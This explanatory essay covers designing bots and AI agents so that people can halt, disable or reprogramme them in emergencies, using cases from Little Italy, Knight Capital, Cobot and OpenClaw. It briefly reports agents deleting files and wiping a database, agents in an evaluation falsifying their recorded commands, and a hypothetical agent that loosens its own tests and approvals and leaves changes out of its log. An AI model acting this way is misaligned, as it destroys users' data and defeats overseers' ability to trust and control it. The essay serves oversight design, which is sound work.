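# Designing bots to be easy to stop and reprogramme in emergencies

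## What it means to reprogramme a bot in an emergency

A bot is a program that acts by itself in a setting it shares with people or other programs. It might be a chat room character that answers whoever talks to it, or an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on somebody's computer. A bot's owner (many writers say "operator") is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. Some bots start doing harm after they have gone into service, and the owner may be asleep or may not know why it is happening. Designing for that situation means deciding in advance who can step in, what they can switch off or change, and how fast they can do it.

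Miranda Mowbray's *Ethics for Bots* (2002) sets out the core advice. She worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol and gave the paper at a systems-research conference in Baden-Baden. Most of the short paper covers other problems with bots, such as people mistaking them for humans or bots spying on conversations. The advice on emergencies takes up little more than a page near the end, and it came from problems in online communities, especially one called Little Italy.

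### Little Italy and its bots

Little Italy was a MOO, a text-only online community. MOO stands for "MUD, Object-Oriented", and MUD stands for "Multi-User Dungeon". *Mudding*, by Pavel Curtis, who ran a MOO called LambdaMOO, describes a MUD as a program that connects many users over a network to a shared database of rooms, exits and objects. Typing "look" brings up a written description of the room, and typing "go east" moves the user to the next one. Anything typed after "say" appears on the screens of everyone in the room.

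Users could also add their own rooms and objects, and on LambdaMOO they could program those objects in a built-in language. Curtis mentions a cuckoo clock that chimed the hours without anyone touching it. A bot goes further than the clock because it has a name and a description, and it talks. Other users also saw a human only as a name, a description and lines of text, so bots and humans were easy to confuse.

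Little Italy was a lively Italian-language place that ran on Curtis's software. *Neither Male or Female* (Mowbray, 2000), an earlier article about how its members presented themselves, drew on 400 characters that had visited within one month.

One of the regulars was a bot called Gnagna, which stole things. Users whose possessions had vanished sent it pleading messages. One man, whose friends had told him that Gnagna was a girl who fancied him, thought its limited conversation was a code and asked Mowbray how to decipher it. Gnagna's programmer had worked on it for several years and had given it some ability to learn from its experiences in the MOO. He admitted that he did not always know why it did what it did.

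The factory bots did far more damage, though nobody had designed them to be a nuisance. Little Italy had introduced its own money, which members could earn by programming useful objects or working in a virtual factory. Some users learned to make bots that worked in the factory for them 24 hours a day. The bots' wages increased the money supply so much that prices soared, the currency collapsed and the citizens went back to barter. Mowbray reports that this happened before the MOO's economists could work out what was going wrong. Each bot was doing a permitted job in a permitted way, and none would have looked faulty if inspected on its own.

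### Why a bot should be easy to change

Mowbray argues that bots sometimes cause harm because their programmers want them to, and sometimes because other users goad them into it. A conscientious designer can do a good deal about both, by not building a bot to be antisocial and by making it hard to provoke. But harm can also arise through nobody's fault, from what may be a combination of the bot's programming, the actions and moods of the people who deal with it, the behaviour of other bots, the environment and the community's economy. No designer can work through all those combinations beforehand, and Mowbray judges it "difficult if not impossible" to design an interesting bot that behaves well in every one. If good design cannot rule out bad behaviour, somebody has to be able to correct it when it appears. She concludes that an ethically designed bot "should aim to be easy to reprogramme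 in case of emergencies".

Two things make it hard to reprogramme a bot in an emergency. One is the opacity that Gnagna's programmer described. The other is that in some communities, bots keep running while their programmers are away and hard to contact. This second problem has persisted beyond the MOOs. *Botender* (2025), a paper about a system that lets communities design their bots together, notes that online communities often depend on bots built by outsiders.

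Mowbray thinks that having the bot correct itself instead works only for offences a program can detect without having to tell that it has hurt someone's feelings, such as spamming, which it can detect by counting messages. She adds that a programming mistake or an unexpected interaction could also disable the self-correction. The first problem has become less serious since 2002, because modern language models can detect an offended reply far better than any MOO bot could. The second still applies, because a bot with the wrong criteria for spam will use the same criteria when it reviews its own deletions.

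The argument depends heavily on the word "interesting". A designer can check everything a bot with one fixed task might do, so such a bot hardly needs an emergency plan beyond an off switch. The case for easy correction gets stronger as a bot can do more things and works in a more varied environment. The argument does not settle who should have the power to make changes.

From there she arrives at her recommendations:

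- Users with a complaint should be able to reach the programmer, or some other responsible human, through the bot itself. She calls this the first defence.
- The bot should make it reasonably clear what will follow from dealing with it. (A program in Little Italy broke this rule: it offered a command whose name promised a pleasant message to another user, and the message was mildly unpleasant.)
- The design should be modular and well documented, and it should be possible to disable specific actions.
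- When the programmer is unavailable, the community's staff, or other responsible users who are regularly there, should be able to reprogramme the bot.
- The community may want public rules of conduct for bots, which state when someone may reprogramme one by force.
- Because staff can have bad motives too, it may be safer to let them only switch things off, and to make them answerable to the users.

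She derived this list by reasoning from cases. The paper gives good reasons for each item, but it doesn't measure how much any of them helps, because she did not build a bot to these rules and time how quickly people could bring it under control.

### Halting, disabling, reprogramming

For most of the paper, Mowbray uses "reprogramme" for any forcible change to a bot. Towards the end, she separates full reprogramming from the power to disable groups of actions and the cruder power to disable the bot entirely. These need different words because they require different things of the person intervening.

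**Halting** a bot means stopping all of it. **Disabling** means blocking one action or action group while the rest of the bot keeps running. An action group is a set of related actions that people switch on and off together, such as everything that deletes posts. **Reprogramming** a bot means changing what it will do when it runs again, by altering its code, settings, instructions, memory or, if it has one, its trained model.

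Halting a bot requires the least knowledge, because the operator does not need to know which part has gone wrong. It also stops harm that nobody has noticed yet. But it stops everything useful the bot was doing as well, and may leave a job half finished. Halting changes nothing inside the bot, so the fault will still be there if someone restarts it.

Disabling a single action keeps the bot's useful parts running, provided someone can tell which action is causing the harm and someone has already built a switch for it. *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), a study of software bots in open-source projects, recommends giving maintainers an easy way to pause a bot or turn it off at any time, as well as finer control over its actions than just silencing its comments. Maintainers would want both because a bot whose comments irritate every contributor may also be running tests that the project depends on.

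Only reprogramming removes the fault. It is also the slowest of the three, since someone with access and skill has to find the cause and then write a change that does not add another fault. With a bot like Gnagna, the search for a cause may fail. Rollback, the return to an earlier version that is known to have worked, is a shortcut because it requires only the knowledge that the trouble began after some change. It would not have helped Little Italy's currency, because the factory bots had no better earlier version.

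In an emergency, operators should halt or disable a bot first and reprogramme it later, because reprogramming takes longer. This applies the advice in Jennifer Mace's *Generic mitigations* (2020), a piece on internet service outages produced with Google, that engineers should stop the damage first and investigate afterwards. She recommends preparing a few "generic mitigations", measures that help against many kinds of failure and that engineers can use before they fully understand the current one. She measures success by "time to mitigate" instead of "time to fix", for the good reason that understanding a fault is very hard to speed up, since engineers would mostly not have made faults they could easily find.

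Mace qualifies her rule by noting that people still need a rough idea of what sort of failure they face, and that controls nobody has practised using tend not to work in an emergency. But the rule does show what else Little Italy might have tried. Workers kept receiving wages while the economists looked for the cause. Someone could have shut the factory as soon as prices began to look strange. Honest workers would have lost pay, but the money supply would have stayed constant during the search for the cause.

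### Correction time

How much a quick stop is worth depends on how fast the harm accumulates. Google's reliability engineers have described this for internet services. In *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, Taylor (2019) draws users' happiness as a line that slopes downwards during an incident, so the damage depends on how steep the slope is and how long it lasts. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, Sachto (2022) divides the duration into the time until someone learns of the problem and the time from then until users are happy again.

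With bots it helps to divide the second part further, because the person who learns of the harm is often not a person who can stop it. Correction time is then the sum of four stages: noticing the harm, reaching someone with the power to act, deciding what to do, and waiting for the fix to take hold. If the harm arrives at a steady rate,

harm before the fix = rate of harm × correction time.

A hypothetical bot helps run a discussion forum. It has five action groups: reading posts, replying to them, sending private messages, deleting posts and suspending accounts. One evening it begins deleting 30 harmless posts a minute. In the first version of this example, only the owner can intervene. In the second, the forum's staff have a switch that disables deletion.

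| Stage | Only the owner can act | Staff can disable deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reaching someone who can act | 20 minutes | none |
| Deciding | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The fix taking hold | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Correction time | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Posts lost | 900 | 240 |

The switch saves 660 posts, 600 of them because staff no longer have to find the owner. A programmer who could repair the bot instantly once reached would save only 90. Once staff have the switch, noticing the problem is the longest stage and accounts for half of the remaining loss, so that stage should be improved next. Sachto gives the example of an alert that relies on logs that take five minutes to arrive, which delays every detection by five minutes. This forum would lose another 150 posts to that delay.

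The number of posts lost depends as much on how fast the bot deletes them as on how long it runs. If the bot could delete no more than 10 posts a minute, it would delete at most 300 in 30 minutes and 80 in 8 minutes.

With deletion off, the bot can still read, reply and send messages, which a halt would have prevented. If the rule that misjudged the posts also decides whose account to suspend, the staff should disable suspension as well. Real spam will stay up until the owner reprogrammes the bot, and the 240 posts are still missing.

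The model's weakest assumption is that harm occurs at a steady rate. Harm can accelerate, as it does when two bots trigger each other's replies. Suppose the deletions begin at 30 a minute and the rate doubles every ten minutes. About 320 posts are then deleted in eight minutes and about 3,030 in thirty. The slow response therefore allows more than nine times as many deletions as the quick one, compared with less than four times as many at a steady rate. A rising rate strengthens the case for a fast, crude control over a slow, exact one.

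The formula is more useful for a single incident than for a record of many. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Štěpán Davidovič used simulation to show that averages such as mean time to recovery are poor guides to decisions and trends. A fall in an owner's average correction time since last year is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

The model does not apply when a single action does all the damage at once. If the forum bot could erase the whole archive with one command, there would be no rate of damage to multiply by the correction time, and correcting the bot in eight minutes rather than thirty would save nothing.

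Very fast bots come close to this even when they work through their targets one by one, because they soon have nothing left to destroy. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching the screen might have saved some of them, but the forum's staff, who need four minutes to notice, would have saved none. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a case in which the coding agent Cursor took nine seconds to wipe a company's database. Protection against actions like these has to be in place before the bot acts, either as a check that can refuse the command or as a backup that the bot cannot reach.

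## Building the bot from separate, documented parts

The forum's staff could switch off deletion and keep the rest of the bot running only because its programmer had kept deletion separate from everything else. If the programmer had mixed the deletion code into the code for reading and judging posts, the staff would have had to halt the whole bot. Mowbray recommends a modular and well documented design in a single sentence but does not explain how to achieve one. The classic advice on where to divide a program is thirty years older than her paper.

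### Where to divide a program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) examined where to draw the boundaries between a program's modules. Programmers already split large programs into modules, and he noted that even the systems usually cited as problem cases were highly modular. He defined a module as a responsibility that one person or team takes on, which need not match a single stretch of code.

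His example is a small program that makes an index. It reads a list of lines, makes every rotation of each line so that each word comes first once, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module, with separate modules to read the lines, rotate them, sort the rotations and print the result. That works, but every module directly accesses the same stored text, so a programmer who later changes how the program packs characters into memory has to change every module.

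Parnas instead starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each one to a module that hides it from the others. In his version, one module stores the lines, and the other modules request a character by its line, word and position. A change in how the text is packed then affects only the storage module. He called this criterion "information hiding".

The paper's evidence is an example that Parnas reasons through, a program small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. He finds the second version easier to understand, but admits that this is subjective. He also admits that he drew one boundary badly, because he specified that the rotation module would return its results in a fixed order, which no other module needed. Since the inventor of the principle made this mistake in a small program, a bot's programmer should expect to get some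 boundaries wrong too.

Parnas was thinking of changes that designers foresee and have time to make. Keeping a change local also helps a stranger who has to intervene at night, because they have less code to read and can break less of it. But a programmer preparing for emergencies needs to list the things somebody may want to stop separately, as well as the things likely to change, and the two lists will differ. For example, the way a bot stores posts may change every year without ever hurting anyone.

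He also points out that if the lower-level modules never depend on the higher ones, an operator can cut off the upper levels and still have a useful program. In the forum bot, reading and logging should keep working when deletion is switched off. If the bot logs a post only as a side effect of judging it for deletion, turning off deletion also stops the log that people need to find out what happened.

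Mowbray adds her own condition that it should be difficult to make a bot harmful merely by disabling some of its action groups. Suppose the forum bot suspends accounts for a week and then lifts the suspensions itself. Disabling the lifting would then make every suspension permanent. A safer design has the bot set an end date when it suspends an account, so the forum's own software restores the account even if the bot isn't running.

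### The parts of a bot

Parnas's method divides the forum bot into six parts. In the table, "minutes" means that somebody can make the change without touching the code, and "release" means that somebody has to write, test and install a new version of the code.

| Part | Changes that take minutes | Changes that need a release | Hidden link that can spread a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input, which reads posts | Which sections of the forum the bot reads | Handling a new post format | If input starts dropping quoted text, the spam rule judges shorter posts and may score them differently |
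| Decision-making | The spam threshold, if it is a setting | The spam rule itself | Deletion and suspension may both use the same spam score |
| Action code | Turning an action off, if it has a switch | How an action works, such as hiding a post instead of erasing it | Deleting a post may also send its author a private message |
| Memory | Restoring yesterday's copy | The layout of the records | Old code may be unable to read records in a new layout |
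| Timetable | Pausing a scheduled job | Adding a new kind of trigger | A resumed job may work through its whole backlog at once |
| Settings | Any existing value | Adding a setting | Two parts may use one value for different purposes |

The bot's timetable is easy to overlook. If the staff pause an hourly clean-up while they look into a complaint and resume it six hours later, a bot that saves up missed runs will do six hours' deleting at once. The bot's memory can make a repair look complete when it isn't. After the owner corrects the spam rule, a member whom the old rule marked as a spammer stays marked until someone clears the record.

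### The parts of an AI agent

In an AI agent, a language model decides what to do. The agent also has written instructions, memory files, tools (functions for things like searching the web or editing a file) and a program, often called a harness, that passes text to the model and turns its output into actions. The harness has a large effect on performance. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) cite a set of 50 app-development tasks on which the same model scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another.

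**Instructions** are the quickest part to change. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, keeps its operating instructions, persona and notes about the user in plain text files, which are listed on the *Agent workspace* page of its documentation. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that editing these files requires no compiling or deployment. The agent loads its operating instructions at the start of each session, so whoever edits them in an emergency should also start a new session. A written instruction is only text for the model to take into account. Adding "never delete files" takes a minute and may well work, but the agent can still delete files. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the notes about tools in the instruction file do not control which tools are available.

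Old instructions can return when somebody changes the code that loads them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that its developer, xAI, blamed an update to upstream code that had brought deprecated instructions back into use. One of them described the bot as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, and engineers had to try removing lines to find the ones responsible. Keeping a bot's instructions in a separate file gives little protection if code elsewhere can add others.

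**The model** is, for these purposes, a single part that the owner keeps or replaces whole, because nobody can remove one behaviour from a trained model as cleanly as they can delete a line of code. Programs select a model by name, but replacing it often takes more than changing that name in one setting. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 3,931 changes in which open-source projects moved off models that providers had shut down. In 94% of them, programmers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name into it, and in 26% they had to change the name in three or more files. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of 6 added lines, and agents needed 63. Applications built on a fine-tuned model (one with extra training for a particular job) needed 693, because the extra training does not carry over to a new model. Some replacement models also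 rejected settings that the old one had accepted, so changing the name alone did not restore service.

Replacing the model changes what the bot does, even if everything else stays the same. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three OpenAI models by changing only the model's name and asking each model 900 test questions 50 times. Between 12% and 24% of the questions, depending on the test and the pair of models, had a reliably different success rate. On a test of following instructions, one upgrade raised the average score by 1.9 percentage points, but 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. A single request in a business application may pass through separate prompts for checking safety, classifying the request and writing the answer. *AI Assurance* (2026) therefore recommends rechecking every prompt and treating a change of model as a full release. In an emergency, this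 is a reason to go back to a model the owner has already run with the current instructions rather than try a new one. This is possible only while the provider still offers the earlier model.

**Memory files** are also quick to edit or restore, but changing how the agent selects what to recall requires a new software release. Deleting a false note may not be enough, because the agent may learn the same false information again if the conversation it came from is still stored. OpenClaw, for example, keeps long-term notes in the same folder as its instructions but keeps transcripts of past sessions in a database elsewhere.

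**Tools** can be removed from the agent's list in minutes, but rewriting one requires a new release. The usual hidden link between tools is that two of them can do the same job. For example, a coding agent that loses its file-editing tool can still edit files if it has access to a command line. OpenClaw's skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for particular jobs, have a less obvious link. Several folders can hold skills, and when two skills share a name, the one in the agent's own workspace takes precedence. If the owner deletes a faulty skill from the workspace, an older one with the same name in another folder may take its place.

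**The surrounding program** has settings that take minutes to change, such as time limits and which actions need approval, while changing its code requires a release. Gertler and colleagues divide this layer further, keeping two parts separate only if they can fail separately. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and permissions determine what it may do within those limits without asking. An agent can destroy the contents of its own workspace while the sandbox works perfectly, and careful permissions don't help once a process has escaped the sandbox. If a control is labelled only "security", people can't tell which of the two it changes. The program also controls when the agent runs. Bau Lab describes OpenClaw agents that wake about every 30 minutes and also run scheduled tasks, so an agent keeps running after its owner stops talking to it.

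Faults in these outer parts can look like faults in the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes outside the model were responsible.

| Part | What Anthropic changed | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Lowered the default amount of reasoning | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
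| Memory handling | Meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, but cleared it on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction | Added limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic could undo each change without touching the others because the parts were separate. The faults were still slow to find, because the changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The setting was the easiest of the three to reverse but took the longest to correct. Almost all of that time went on noticing the problem and deciding what to do, because Anthropic had lowered the setting deliberately and first tried to make the option more visible.

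### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. SMARS counts as a bot because it acted by itself in a market it shared with other firms' programs. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reconstructed how SMARS failed.

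According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which was to launch on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers, where it could still run. The programmers also reused the yes-or-no flag that had once activated Power Peg, intending "yes" to activate the new code instead.

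Power Peg originally stopped sending orders when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. The old function could still start, but it would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

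From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

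Knight's technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the flag start Power Peg on those servers as well. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges.

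Knight tried to fix the problem with a rollback, which is normally a sensible first move. The older version had presumably done no harm the week before because no incoming order had the flag set. By 1 August the orders had changed, and Knight had never run the old code with the new orders. A "last good version" therefore has to include the code, the settings and the meaning of the incoming data, all of which must match.

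Two boundaries would have helped. The first, which Parnas's principle suggests, is between the two pieces of code that depended on the meaning of one flag. Because they shared it, a change to one silently gave the other a new role. A new flag would have taken almost no work, and the eighth server would then have had no reason to start Power Peg, although it might have mishandled the orders in some less expensive way. The second boundary is at the exit from SMARS, where a separate check could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind. The second boundary is more valuable because it would have caught the fault even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed.

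The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident. Once trading had begun, a list of the code version on each server would have shown staff that one server differed from the rest, and that removing the new code would make the others match the faulty one. Staff also needed a rule for when to disconnect SMARS from the market. Knight could have based this rule on the $2 million limit for the account where the unexplained trades piled up. Senior staff saw that account growing when the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and the limit was not linked to the sending of orders. At the incident's average rate, disconnecting after ten minutes would have kept the loss to around $100 million.

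### What emergency documentation has to contain

Emergency documentation is for someone who did not write the bot and has a few minutes to act, so it should be short. One page would be enough for the forum bot. It should be stored somewhere people can reach when the bot's server is down.

| Entry | On the forum bot's page |
| --- | --- |
| Actions | Reads posts, replies, sends private messages, deletes posts, suspends accounts |
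| Switches | "Deletion off" blocks new deletions within a minute. It does not restore posts, and it does not stop the bot suspending accounts |
| Dependencies | Deletion and suspension use the same spam rule. Every deletion sends the author a message |
| Settings and credentials | Where the settings file is, where the bot's forum password is, and who can cancel that password |
| Last good version | Code, settings and memory as of 3 June, which work only with the forum software installed in May |
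| Order of steps | 1. Turn deletion off. 2. Look at the last ten suspensions, and turn suspension off if any seems wrong. 3. Watch the forum for two minutes. 4. If posts are still disappearing, halt the bot. 5. Ring the owner. Leave any rollback to the owner |

The entry on switches must list what each switch leaves running. Otherwise, a volunteer might turn deletion off overnight and find in the morning that the bot has suspended a hundred members. Step 4 sets a time after which staff stop investigating and halt the bot, which is the rule Knight lacked. Step 3 sends the volunteer to the forum because the bot's own record may be wrong. Gertler and colleagues report a case in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had spread techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. Investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

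For an AI agent, the last good version has to include the model's name, the instructions, the memory files, the tool list and the version of the surrounding program. OpenClaw recommends backing up the agent's workspace with Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, but leaving out the settings, credentials and session records. This helps protect secrets, but someone who restores last Tuesday's workspace gets last Tuesday's instructions with today's settings, the kind of mismatch that harmed Knight. The owner also needs a private, dated copy of the settings.

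Documents also go out of date. Knight had a written description of its risk controls, but the SEC found it incomplete and partly inaccurate, and reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could assess the controls. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the description from the agent's actual configuration wherever possible, so that it stays current. They propose recording five things: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, important changes during the run, and the state at the end. The record of each change should include the old and new values, who requested it and who authorised it.

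The record of changes during a run matters because some agents can now edit their own harness. In one imagined example, an agent loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then disables the approval that tool required. Each edit might pass as an improvement, yet the final configuration barely resembles the one the owner wrote down. Such an agent could also leave a change out of its own log, so Gertler and colleagues, who give the example, want the record kept where the agent cannot write to it. Automatic records can keep the list of tools and versions accurate, but a person still has to work out what a switch fails to stop and when to give up and halt the bot.

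### Rehearsing and timing it

The owner can test the page by giving it to a member of staff who did not write the bot. For the forum bot, the owner sets up a copy on a test forum and, without warning, introduces a fault, perhaps by lowering the spam threshold until the bot deletes harmless posts. The member of staff has only the page and the usual contacts. An observer measures each stage of the correction time, from the start of the fault until posts stop disappearing.

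The timings show what to improve. In the earlier example, staff took three minutes to decide. Suppose they take nine in a rehearsal because the switch is labelled "moderation" and the volunteer cannot tell whether it also stops the bot's replies. At 30 deletions a minute, the bot would delete 180 more posts in those six extra minutes of a real incident, and a better label would prevent most of those deletions. A second rehearsal should include a rollback, which will expose any mismatch between code, settings and data. The owner should repeat both rehearsals after a new release or a change of model.

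Rehearsals can cause losses if test data stays in use afterwards. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, and every rehearsal plan should include such a check. The SEC criticised the firm for making only narrow fixes like this one without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, as one did in August 2012.

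The support for rehearsing comes more from engineers' experience, such as Mace's warning that unpractised controls tend to fail, than from measurements of how much time it saves. But a rehearsal at least gives owners measurements for their own bot.

### The case against modularity

Dividing a program into separate parts takes effort, and the benefit is uncertain. Kim's data include 115 model changes in applications that already sent their requests through a separate layer designed to make models interchangeable. The median fix added 20 lines in these applications, compared with 8 in applications without such a layer. The share of fixes made after the old model had shut down was 70% with the layer and 72% without it. The data show no sign of the expected benefit, but they do not show that the layer made things worse, because larger applications are probably more likely to have one.

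Separation can also slow a program down. Parnas conceded that his design would usually run less efficiently if programmers implemented it in the obvious way, because the computer would switch between modules so often. His remedy was a tool that combined separately written modules into faster code. The delay hardly matters for a forum bot, which spends most of its time waiting for posts. It is a real disadvantage for trading programs that compete on speed, though Knight's losses suggest that a check on outgoing orders would have been worth some delay.

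For AI agents, the drawback of separate parts is the extra text the model has to process. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, built a coding agent whose parts they could turn on and off separately, and tested it on 200 tasks of recreating whole programs. With every part on, the agent scored 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the bare version and processed 7% to 16% more prompt text, depending on the model. One addition, a set of general-purpose helper agents, lowered the score with both models and increased the prompt text by 52% with one of them.

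A harder objection is that harm can arise from the interaction of parts that each work as intended. The memory fault in Claude Code arose from the interaction of the handling of past conversation, the connection to the model and the model's extended reasoning. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Hu and colleagues also found that the parts of their agent were not independent. Adding only history compression lowered one model's score by almost 5 points, yet the version with every part, including compression, did best. They measured task success, not harm, and they added parts to a bare agent, whereas an emergency switch removes a part from a complete one. Still, the result suggests that disabling one action group may change how the rest of the bot behaves.

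Part of the answer is to check the whole bot's output as well as what happens inside each part, as Knight could have done with its outgoing orders. This check works whichever combination of parts caused the trouble, but it would not have caught Little Italy's factory bots.

The other part is to test the bot with the switch settings people will use. Five action groups have 32 on/off combinations, and the forum bot's owner could try all of them on the test forum, whereas twenty groups have more than a million. Dividing the actions into more groups gives staff more precise control, but it also makes it more likely that in an emergency they will put the bot into a state that nobody has run before.

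## Disabling single actions

By 2000 LambdaMOO, the community that Curtis ran, had a bot called Cobot, with actions that people could turn off separately. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues built it to count who talked to, hugged or poked whom, and to answer questions about the results (*Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2000). Users directed about three in every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot before it offered these statistics, and more than 50 afterwards. Some people repeatedly asked it questions aloud, and its answers filled everyone's screen.

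Cobot's programmers added a "silence" command that any user could give. It stopped Cobot speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, but Cobot could still whisper an answer to the person who had asked. The programmers also let Cobot's owners and a chosen group of regulars make it ignore a particular player. Cobot then did nothing for that player except occasionally mention that it was ignoring them.

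"Silence" blocks one action for everybody, which helps when Cobot is too loud. If one player is goading Cobot, the ignore list blocks nearly every action for that player and keeps the service going for everyone else. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account, adds that Cobot had a built-in limit on how often it could act unprompted. Mowbray suggests another automatic limit, keeping a bot quiet when the room is already noisy.

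LambdaMOO also had a "gag" command, which hid all of an object's text from the user who used it. Everyone else in the room still saw the spam.

The random time limit suited a talkative bot, because nobody had to remember to turn its speech back on. It would be a bad choice for the forum bot's deletion switch, because deletion might resume overnight before anyone had fixed the fault. An action disabled in an emergency should stay off until a person turns it back on. Isbell and colleagues thought their controls were about the minimum necessary, and some users still complained about spam. The researchers did not measure how much quieter the room became.

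### From request to refusal

A switch needs an enforcement point, a place outside the bot's own decision-making where a program checks each action and allows or refuses it. If the forum's staff have turned deletion off and the bot then tries to delete another post it classes as spam, the program refuses the deletion.

1. The bot sends a request to delete the post, with a request number. It cannot delete the post directly, because it does not have the password for doing so.
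2. The enforcement point looks up the current setting for the action group "delete posts".
3. The setting is off, so the enforcement point refuses. If the setting were on, it would delete the post using its own password.
4. It records the request, the setting and the result in a log that the bot cannot edit.
5. It sends the bot a refusal, which states that staff have turned deletion off and that trying again will not help.

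The arrangement depends on the bot not having its own copy of the password in step 1. If it has one, it can delete posts without going through the enforcement point, and the switch works only as long as the bot's code complies with it.

Step 5 matters because a bot that receives no answer may treat the silence as a network fault and keep trying, or may report that the post was sent. *AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations* (2024), a design for conversations between several AI agents, includes such a notice. The agent that manages the conversation, called the convener, can mute another agent. The muted agent can still send messages to the group, but nobody receives them, and it learns this from the mute notice. Its whispers and requests to speak still get through.

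The convener can also read the blocked messages to decide when to lift the mute. The forum's staff could use their log in the same way, because the refused requests show which posts the bot would have deleted. After repairing the spam rule, the owner can check new refusals before turning deletion back on.

These five steps assume that the bot makes one request at a time and that every part is working, but bots often work through queues. If the forum bot judges posts in batches, it may have 200 deletions waiting when the staff turn deletion off. If the enforcement point checked them only as they joined the queue, all 200 will still go through, which takes nearly seven minutes at 30 a minute. The enforcement point should check each action just before carrying it out.

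Staff also need to see which actions are waiting in the queue. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents. In one, an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and got it to move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. On the forum, staff should review or empty the queue before they turn deletion back on.

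An action can also be half finished when somebody turns it off. Suspending a member might take three steps: blocking the login, setting an end date and notifying the member. If the enforcement point stops the second step, the member is locked out indefinitely. For a short action like this, the enforcement point should check once at the start and then let the action finish. The programmer can reduce the damage further by having the bot set the end date before it blocks the login. In a clear-out of 500 posts, the enforcement point should check before each post, because stopping after any one of them leaves the forum usable.

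The enforcement point needs to check whether an action is still allowed on every attempt, including retries. A bot may send a request, get no answer and send it again two minutes later, after staff have turned the action off. If the enforcement point reused its earlier decision, it could let the disabled action through. The request number lets the enforcement point recognise a repeat and avoid sending a member the same private message twice.

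To save time, the enforcement point may keep a copy of the settings and refresh it periodically. With a refresh every 60 seconds, a switch can take up to a minute to work, and the forum can lose up to 30 posts in that time. A refresh every 5 seconds cuts the loss to two or three posts. If several copies of the bot run on different servers, each with its own stored settings, deletions stop completely only when the last server has refreshed.

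Finally, the lookup may fail, perhaps because the settings are on another server that has crashed. The enforcement point then has to allow or refuse the action without knowing whether the staff have disabled it. It should refuse deletions, since leaving a spam post up for an hour does less harm than permanently losing a good one. It can still allow the bot to read posts. In either case, it should alert the staff.

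If the enforcement point relies on the last known setting when it loses contact with the settings server, the bot can keep deleting even though staff turned deletion off just after the connection broke. Refusing the action instead means that every crash of the settings server stops the bot removing real spam. The owner should choose the default for each action in advance, by asking which mistake would be easier to undo.

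### A written ban and a withdrawn permission

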